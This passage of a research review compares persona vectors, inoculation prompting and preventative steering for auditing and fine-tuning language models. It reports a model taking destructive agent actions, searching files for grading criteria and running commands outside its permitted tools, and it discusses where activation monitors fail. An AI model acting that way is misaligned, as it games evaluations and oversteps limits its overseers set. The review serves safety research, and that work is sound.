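Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried a screen that uses only outputs. It scores the model's unsteered answers to 20–40 questions and labels a trait natural if the average score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to give examples, and steerable otherwise. These labels matched the full sweep's on 49 of 53 traits for Qwen and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss, and the screen needed about a thirtieth as much generation as the steered sweep. Always guessing the most common label would have matched on 28 and 29 traits, respectively.

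Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the label and the screen's prediction both depend partly on the same cutoff of 70. Under the written rules, a trait with a baseline below 70 can't be natural. But nine of the ten disagreements were traits that the screen selected for a sweep and that were labelled natural after it, so the two baselines presumably came from different samples. The tenth was optimism in gpt-oss, which started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points. Zeng and colleagues count it as steerable, although it doesn't fit any of their three definitions exactly.

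The screen is enough for a developer who wants to know how a model behaves by default. It would also have supported most of a main finding from the audit, that the clinical traits a psychologist considered desirable were nearly always natural. The sweep measures how far each trait can move, which matters to someone who plans to steer the model or worries that others will. It also let Zeng and colleagues test pairs of traits. Adding two vectors weakened both traits in 40 of 171 pairs, and in all 40 both traits were steerable.

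The audit depends heavily on its judge, gpt-oss-20b, which also scored its own answers. Zeng and colleagues compared the judge with GPT-4.1-mini on a third model's text and found similar trends, but for only three traits. They also did not use random vectors as controls.

### Detecting misaligned models across families

An auditor may want to know whether a fine-tuned model has become misaligned. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. For each one, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation on 115 prompts from the fine-tuned model's. This direction separated the two models' activations with 99.6% accuracy (one error in 230) in every family.

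That figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect misalignment in a new model, because Syed tested the direction on the same prompts that produced it. The test also compared one model before and after a known change, while an auditor would need to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. As a control, Syed trained a Qwen model on secure code and found 50% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0. An effect of exactly zero is odd, since two groups always differ along the line between their averages unless those averages are the same. Perhaps training on secure code barely changed the activations. A better control would be harmless fine-tuning that clearly changes the model.

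A simple output test would also have detected these models. Syed measured misalignment by counting answers that contained code when they shouldn't, using a text-matching program rather than a language-model judge. The original models gave 4 such answers out of 115, while the fine-tuned ones gave between 43 and 76.

Syed's more original experiment tested whether a direction from one model family works in another. Syed fitted a linear map between two models' activations and used it to transfer the direction. Accuracy was 77% to 90% for five pairs of models, but some other results were too uncertain to use. For example, the accuracy for Llama to Gemma was 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 97%.

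Steering with a transferred direction removed up to 46 of the unwanted code answers, but random or perpendicular vectors often did about as well. Directions taken from the same model outperformed these control vectors in three of the four model families. Transferred directions might therefore help screen unfamiliar models, but there is little reason to trust them to correct their behaviour.

### Reusing a direction after fine-tuning

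Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that it can be risky to keep using a model's old directions after updating it. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, before and after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment. The two truth directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. After they fine-tuned models to play historical characters, the new probes stayed close to the old one.

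The old probe was still useful after the rotation. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used retrained probes, but the original one showed an equal or larger shift of false statements towards "true" in the misaligned models. These were truth probes rather than persona vectors, and other kinds of training may change a model less. In OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri found similarities of 0.89 to 0.96 between activations on harmful answers before and after preference training, but this measures how far the activations moved, not whether a trait's direction rotated.

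Persona vectors from early in OLMo-3's pretraining still steer well, but an old direction that steers well may detect the trait poorly. Fine-tuning can also shift all the projections without changing the trait, so a monitor's old threshold may no longer fit. The safe procedure is to test an old direction on new labelled examples and reset its threshold after every update, which adds work to monitoring.

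Sturgeon and colleagues also learned something from the truth probes that behaviour alone did not show. In Llama, emergent misalignment made the model defend false claims when challenged 56% of the time, and a thorough form of character training made it do so 62% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the relevant false claims rose by 0.28 in the misaligned model but by only 0.12 after character training. This suggests that similar behaviour can come with different internal changes. The difference would be more useful to an auditor if it predicted the models' later behaviour.

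### What developers document

Developers have more often demonstrated persona directions on their own models than documented using them routinely. For example, OpenAI's early-warning result at 5% bad data came from models that its researchers fine-tuned for the experiment. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic suggested it intended to use persona vectors to improve future versions of Claude.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an investigation that used persona vectors. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, researchers wanted to know why the model sometimes took destructive actions while working as an agent. When they steered it with "rigor" vectors, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", the model deliberated more and made about 5–6% fewer destructive tool calls. Steering with vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful", increased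 these calls by about 4%.

The researchers also measured activations along these directions without steering. In the five actions before a destructive call, the readings for rigor and negative emotions were 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than usual. This difference helps explain the behaviour, but it would be a poor warning signal, because for normally distributed readings with equal spread it gives an AUROC of only about 0.56 to 0.64.

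Anthropic came closer to routine monitoring with sparse-autoencoder latents. During post-training, an automated system periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those in which the activity of chosen latents was at or above the 99th percentile. It then grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. In another, latents for snooping and bypassing security were active while the model used a desktop menu to run commands outside its permitted tools. Most of these latents represent kinds of action rather than characters, so they are at best related to persona latents. A judge could also have recognised both behaviours from the commands in the transcripts, and the summary includes no false-alarm rate or comparison with a judge.

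Labels like these can also mislead a monitor. When researchers strongly amplified a latent for unsafe code, the model stopped searching for credentials and refused instead, apparently because the latent also represents the idea that such code is wrong. High activity in the latent could therefore mean that the model is misbehaving or that it is about to refuse. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion page to the summary, adds that a latent's effects can change during post-training and that the examples came from early versions of the model. Anthropic's monitoring therefore has the same problem of directions becoming outdated.

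## Fine-tuning experiments: adding a vector or adding a prompt

Developers can also use a persona vector earlier, while they fine-tune a model on data that might give it an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector strengthens the trait during fine-tuning, but the finished model usually has less of it than it would have had without the vector. Inoculation prompting does the same with a sentence, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so here too a prompt is an obvious alternative to the vector.

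### Why adding a trait can keep it out

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its error on the training data. If something else already supplies the trait, the weights have less to learn. As a made-up example, suppose that malicious training answers call for an activation of 3 along the "evil" vector. Let $w$ be the part that the weights supply, starting at 0, and $\varepsilon$ the part that the added vector supplies. The error is

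$$L = (3 - w - \varepsilon)^2$$

Without the vector, training raises $w$ to 3 and the model becomes malicious. If the vector adds 2, training raises $w$ only to 1, and $w$ stays at 1 after the vector is removed. If the vector adds 5, training has to lower $w$ to −2 to fit the same answers, so removing the vector leaves the model less malicious than it was before training.

A prompt can play the same role. If an instruction already makes malicious answers more likely, training on them creates less pressure to change the model's general character.

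### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this with GPT-4.1. They rewrote answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used a sentence about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

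The sentence about a malicious assistant sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

The prompt's meaning matters. A prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors protected against misalignment from training on insecure code, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and another called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. The same mechanism would explain why insecure code presented as teaching material doesn't make models malicious, since the presentation already accounts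 for the bad code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In one test, they trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. When tested without the instruction, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally, but hardly briefer than before training. In its account of this research, Anthropic describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting. It also warns that how strongly a prompt elicits a trait only roughly predicts how well it inoculates, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

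### Vector and prompt at the same cost

Both methods can be made stronger, and both can stop the model from learning things it was supposed to learn. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, therefore compared them at strengths that produced similar side-effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers written in capitals. A well-targeted defence should prevent the model from learning the malice while still letting it learn to write in capitals.

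They weakened inoculation by rotating through several prompts instead of repeating one. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time without a defence, 54.8% with three rotating prompts, and 50.8% with the vector at a steering coefficient of 2. The malice score fell from 91.9 to 31.5 with the prompts and to 37.5 with the vector. So the vector had no advantage when both methods reduced capitals by roughly the same amount. Stronger settings of either method prevented nearly all the malice, but also most of the capitals.

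Grant and colleagues also tested whether any vector or sentence would have the same effect. They scaled a random vector and a sycophancy vector to the length of the "evil" vector, and these left 98% and 95% of the malice in place. Random and neutral sentences did no better. With sycophancy prompts, final malice scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

The vector worked much better than prompts when the model was already malicious. Grant and colleagues continued training such a model on malicious data, and the final score was 61.0 points lower with the vector than without a defence, but only 0.7 points lower with the three prompts. Repeating a single prompt helped more than using the three prompts, but in a moderately malicious model it lowered the score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 28.2 for the vector. Raising the vector's coefficient from 0.5 to 9 increased the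 reduction from 8.9 points to 88.4. Varying the number of prompts from one to ten did not give a comparable range.

### What happens to the training signal

To find out why, Grant and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the "evil" vector and the direction in which each training step would move the activations. Without a defence it was 0.0122, so training was strengthening the trait. With the prompts it was close to zero, at 0.0023, and with the vector it was −0.0214. In terms of the made-up example, the prompts supplied about as much of the trait as the data required, while the vector supplied more, so training moved the activations away from the trait.

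When Grant and colleagues forced this push to point away from the vector, without any steering, one pass through the malicious data produced a malice score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it towards the vector made a model malicious even on harmless data, with a score of 97.7. This goes further than most steering experiments because it shows that the persona direction affects how a model acquires a trait.

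But deleting the push along the vector, rather than reversing it, left the malice score at 89.6, so the trait doesn't depend on that direction alone. The same deletion made no difference to how well the prompts defended against the trait.

After fine-tuning with preventative steering, the model's activations lay 7.0 units lower along the "evil" vector than the original model's, but a judge still scored the same model's answers at about 33 out of 100 for malice. Anyone monitoring only projections onto this vector could have rated the fine-tuned model as safer than the original.

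Strong preventative steering seems to work by supplying too much of the trait, rather than by explaining the trait away, which is the usual account of both methods. Explaining the trait away would make the malicious text easier to predict. The prompts did this, lowering the average prediction loss from 3.703 to 3.358, but the vector raised it to 3.968, about as much as a random vector did. In the made-up example, setting $\varepsilon = 7$ also raises the starting error, from 9 to 16, and training still pushes $w$ down. In the real model, the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, close to the point where the push changed sign, but protection kept improving well beyond it.

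### Traits that return with the prompt

A model trained with inoculation prompting may learn to show the unwanted trait only when something like the training prompt is present, which a test without the prompt can miss. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make what the model learns depend on that prompt. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from the change of context between training and testing, which may also make the model show less of the wanted trait.

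Prompts similar to the training cue can bring the trait back, including ones that ask for the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" word as the cue during training on risky advice. Prompts that negated the cue, or replaced it with English synonyms, often still produced misaligned answers, though the results varied widely between training runs.

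Activations may help predict which prompts will bring back a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal states they produced just before the response. Similarity between these states and those from the training context predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. This is a rare case where activations outperform text-only measures, though the evidence covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. The measure compares whole internal states, so it doesn't need a persona direction.

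Preventative steering seems to have an advantage here because a user can't type a vector into a chat. The advantage may be partial, because Grant and colleagues found that the malice left after either defence mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt for the test, so what the model had learned under the vector also depended on context. Inoculation prompting can also be improved. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a selective version reduced this leakage, averaged over five setups, to the level of models trained only on the wanted trait.

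### Nine setups

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Each of its nine setups paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. The researchers tested preventative steering, inoculation prompting and concept ablation, which deletes the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning. They also tested their own method, which first trains a small set of add-on weights to produce the unwanted trait. They keep these weights attached and fixed while the model learns the main task, then remove them.

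The steering vectors came from the inoculation prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote five rephrasings of each prompt and an opposite for each, and the pipeline used these as its contrasting instructions. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether it helps to turn a sentence into a vector before using it.

Riché and colleagues put the nine results on a common scale. For the unwanted trait, 0 is the level before fine-tuning and 1 is the level after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after training on clean data. On average, preventative steering suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting, but kept less of the wanted trait. Concept ablation had a worse trade-off than these two, and the add-on weights had a better one. However, the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to determine how much better any method is.

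The average also puts prompts at a disadvantage. The researchers chose three of the nine setups because prompts fail to produce the unwanted trait in them. One used a model that refuses to write hate speech, one used a base model that follows instructions poorly, and one taught the model a letter-shifting cipher it couldn't yet write. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these three setups, while preventative steering did well in two of them.

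In these setups, a vector worked even though it was made from an ineffective prompt. The pipeline's usual filter rejected every pair of responses, so Riché and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest differences in trait score and added the resulting vector at a coefficient of 5. Steering can apparently magnify an effect that is too weak to be useful in the prompt itself. The inoculation prompt for the cipher described the rule exactly, so the difficulty was in getting the model to follow it.

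### An audit of side-effects

In September 2025, Chen and Arditi published follow-up experiments on preventative steering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserved accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test but didn't check whether models still refused harmful requests.

Tang and colleagues did check this, on the two models from the follow-up and a larger one. They fine-tuned each model on data showing either hallucination or sycophancy while adding the matching vector at coefficients from 0 to 3. Without the vector, fine-tuning raised trait expression to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at a coefficient of 3, and how often attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded.

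| Vector and model | Trait left | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

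The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. MMLU scores and coherence barely moved, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change in refusals.

For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the largest model, HarmBench showed no change, a second test showed fewer successful attacks, and a third showed compliance with unsafe requests rising from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller shifts, such as the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, could be noise. The hallucination result is too large and too consistent across models to dismiss as noise.

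This result suggests that the "hallucination" vector is about more than hallucination. The vector contrasts invented answers with honest ones, and the honest response to an impossible question is often to decline to answer, so the contrast may include a general willingness to respond. Another explanation is that the vector may have limited the damage done by the training data, since Qwen2.5-7B was much easier to attack after training on hallucination data than on sycophancy data (72% against 20%). Tang and colleagues didn't try a random vector, which would show whether the effect depends on this particular direction, or an inoculation prompt, which might have had the same side-effects.

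The audit didn't measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests, so the drop in successful attacks may not be a net benefit. Only output tests on an unrelated behaviour revealed the change in refusals, which a developer who trusted the vector's name wouldn't have looked for.

### Using a vector to teach a trait

The same vector addition can serve the opposite purpose in reinforcement learning. In *VSPO* (vector-steered policy optimisation), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to learn habits they rarely show, such as explaining things at an expert level. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only reward a habit when it appears, so they steered the models to make it appear.

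For each question, the model writes several answers under different steering coefficients $\beta$, for instance from −0.3 to 0.3. An answer's reward is

$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for being correct and $\alpha$ sets how much the habit counts. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, that a correct answer earns 1, and that the model writes answers at −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. If only the most strongly steered answer is wrong, the rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 0.3, with an average of 0.8. Training then favours the mildly steered answer most and discourages the strongly steered one, because steering that far cost it the right answer. No judge has to rate the style, since the coefficient stands in for the rating.

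Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the rewarded answers, so the habit remains after the vector is removed. In preventative steering, by contrast, the steered model learns to reproduce fixed text, and the vector supplies part of the change needed to do so.

Zhang and colleagues compared the vector method with a text baseline, which added an instruction while the model wrote its answers and left it out when updating the weights. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the vector method raised the expertise rating from 26.3 to 64.3, while the instruction raised it only to 30.5. On mathematics problems, the expertise ratings were closer, at 46.1 for the vector method and 39.8 for the instruction. For simple explanations of mathematics problems, the ratings were nearly equal, at 19.9 and 20.1, where lower is simpler. The vector method gave more accurate answers in all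 four comparisons.

The instruction was a weak baseline, though. Asking this small model to write like an expert sometimes made its explanations more elementary. The vector also contained information that the instruction didn't, because it came from 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model had rewritten. A fairer test would use instructions of graded strength with matching rewards, and give the text method some of the stronger model's examples.

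### Choosing between them

The results for malice in one Qwen model don't hold consistently across other models and traits. When Grant and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, the malice score was 0.9 with prompts and 55.8 with the vector. Hallucination was also hard to reduce with vectors in their experiments. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Qwen3-4B, the vector had almost no effect, while prompts lowered the score from 99.2 to 56.3.

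A developer can sometimes predict such failures by measuring the training push before fine-tuning. On Qwen3-4B, the push along the hallucination vector already pointed away from the trait without any defence, so steering had nothing to reverse. The measurement also predicted that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector wouldn't protect against malice. At a coefficient of 5, the "evil" vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector left malice at 81.4. The forecast takes little computation, but it isn't reliable. On Qwen2.5-7B, it suggested that the hallucination vector would work, but the vector had little effect.

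The choice between a vector and a prompt often depends on access to the model. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can add a sentence to the training data, but only the company that runs the service can add a vector. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* examines preventative steering as one of four safeguards for such companies.

For developers with full access, a vector is worth the extra work when the model already has the trait, when they need to set the strength precisely, or when the model won't show the trait on request. The evidence for the first two cases comes mainly from Grant and colleagues' experiments with malice, and for the third from a few setups where the vector needed special handling. A vector might also help with traits that are hard to put into words, but these experiments don't test that because the standard pipeline starts from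 a written description. To keep out a new trait that the model readily shows when asked, a one-sentence prompt works about as well as a vector and is much easier to try.
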